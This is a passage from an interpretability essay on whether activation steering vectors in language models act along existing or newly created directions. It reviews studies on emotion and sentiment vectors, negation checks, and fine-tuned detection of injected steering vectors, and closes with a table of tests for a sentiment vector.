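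To test for a causal effect, they steered with 35 of the vectors while the model read some of the activities. Steering with "blissful" raised an activity's rating by 212 points, enough for it to be chosen about 77% of the time over an activity that had been rated equal, and "hostile" lowered the rating by 303. Across the 35 vectors, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with how strongly each vector's reading correlated with preference without steering. We'd have no reason to expect such agreement from dormant directions. But many emotions differ mainly in how pleasant they are, so a single pleasantness axis could produce most of the pattern, and the 35 results shouldn't be counted as separate confirmations. Removing the vectors while the model chooses would test more directly whether it uses them.

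Readings can also succeed just because of which words a text contains. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) replaced hidden states with averages of fixed word vectors, which are the same in every context. These averages distinguished twelve emotions in stories written to avoid naming them, with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.88. A sentiment vector might therefore track the sentiment of film reviews because harsh ones contain words such as "dull" and "plot holes".

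Negation helps to rule this out. Tigges and colleagues measured the hidden state in GPT-2 small at the negated word in phrases such as "You never fail". Between the first and tenth layers, its position along the difference in means changed sign in 89% of 27 examples, which couldn't happen with a fixed vector for "fail". Sofroniew and colleagues made a similar check by changing only the dose in a message about taking Tylenol. The emotion readings changed as the dose went from safe to dangerous.

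### An existing pathway with an unusual input

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) studied a case that isn't clearly "new" or "existing". They fine-tuned seven models to report whether someone had injected a steering vector and to name its concept. The vector for London, for example, was the hidden state for "Tell me about London" minus the average for 152 neutral words. On 121 concepts absent from the training data, the best model reported 95.5% of injections and named the right concept 71.2% of the time, with no false alarms. Before training, no model reported more than about 8% of injections.

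Researchers tracked the difference between steered and unsteered runs of Gemma 2 9B from the injection at layer 28 up to layer 41. The differences for separate concepts gradually turned towards one shared direction, and their cosine similarity with it rose from about 0.2 to 0.75. The researchers then predicted the final difference from the injected vector and added the prediction directly into layer 41. The model reported an injection with probability 0.503, compared with 0.502 in the full steered run. Adding the original vector at layer 41 gave 0.326, hardly more than adding random noise did.

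An affine map (a matrix plus a fixed vector) predicted the final difference almost as well in the original model (cosine 0.79) as in the fine-tuned one (0.83). But the difference predicted for the original model didn't trigger a report in the fine-tuned one. Fonseca Rivera and Africa conclude that training redirected an existing pathway towards a new output instead of creating a new one.

The affine map deserves less weight than they give it, because its fixed vector accounts for much of its accuracy. In the fine-tuned model, the final differences have a cosine of about 0.75 with the shared direction, so predicting that direction for every concept would score about 0.75. A network also tends to pass on small changes to its activations roughly linearly, whether or not it has a dedicated pathway for them.

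If their interpretation is right, the London vector lies along a direction that natural text about London also activates, and it passes through layers that already carried such information. Yet it produces a report of tampering, which ordinary text about London shouldn't. The reports also depend on the vector's length. Gemma reported none of the injections at half the original length, 56% at the original length and 94% at twice that length. A direction can therefore be an existing feature for one behaviour and have a new role in another, so a claim that the model uses a direction has to name the behaviour.

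### Taking the sentiment vector through the tests

Suppose we have a steering vector s, computed as a difference in mean activations on film reviews, and we already know that adding it changes the model's verdict. The following tests, run in this order, would help show whether s is a new direction or an existing one.

| Test | Result that counts for "existing" | Result that counts for "new" |
|---|---|---|
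| Measure x·s on unseen reviews | Kind and harsh reviews separate, even when negation reverses the wording | Kind and harsh reviews have the same distribution |
| Set the component along s to its average | Verdicts get worse than under a control edit of equal size | Verdicts stay the same |
| Swap the component along s between a kind and a harsh review | The verdict moves by a good part of the whole-state effect | The verdict doesn't move, or moves far more than with the whole state |
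| Steer while holding later units within their natural ranges | The effect survives | The effect disappears |
| Vary the steering strength | The verdict starts to change within the natural gap between reviews | The verdict changes only at many times that gap |

Natural variation is the first test because removing or swapping a component that hardly varies can't tell us much. The vector has to separate the reviews by sentiment, so a high capture fraction isn't enough. Tigges and colleagues checked this on web text in GPT-2 small, using the 0.1% of tokens furthest along the difference in means at each end. GPT-4's classifications matched the sentiment implied by the vector for 80% of these tokens. Together with the negation result, this is evidence that steering uses an existing direction.

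The removal result also supports the view that steering rescales an existing direction, although the removal needs repeating with the difference in means and a control of equal size. If the model's verdicts had stayed the same after the removal, we would next need to train a new probe on the altered states. If that probe could still detect the sentiment, this would suggest that the model has a backup representation of it, and the result wouldn't yet be evidence that steering adds a new direction.

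Tigges and colleagues compared swapping only the sentiment component with swapping the whole activation at the adjective and verb in template reviews given to GPT-2 small. Swapping the sentiment component reduced the logit difference by 55%, and swapping everything reduced it by 75%, so the direction accounted for most of the whole-state effect without exceeding it. The results on real reviews in Pythia-1.4B are less clear. Swapping along the DAS direction reversed 54% of verdicts, but swapping along the difference in means reversed only 17%. DAS may have found more of the model's sentiment signal, or it may have activated a dormant part of the model. A whole-state swap at the same layer would help to decide between these explanations.

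The pathway test is the largest gap. Liu and Chen tried Hidden-Pathway Contribution on pronouns, verb agreement and repeated names, but not on film reviews. Even if s passes every earlier test, a high score would mean that steering reaches the verdict by an unusual route, and s should then be described as an existing direction with a new pathway. A low score would be weaker evidence because the method can miss some kinds of pathway.

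The strength sweep should start well below the natural gap between kind and harsh reviews and continue past it. Breakdown at the highest strengths is weak evidence about the direction. In a study of mathematical concepts, *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) found that steering at a strength of 0.3 moved 48 of 53 concepts the intended way in a 32-billion-parameter model. In a separate test on pairs of related concepts, the effect no longer followed the steering direction at strengths of 1.3 and above. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly suggests that incoherent text under strong steering towards anger comes from states unlike any the model has encountered.

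The strength at which the effect begins is more informative. If the effect appears only when the push is many times the natural gap between reviews along s, that gap is probably too small to affect the verdict, even if it tracks sentiment well.
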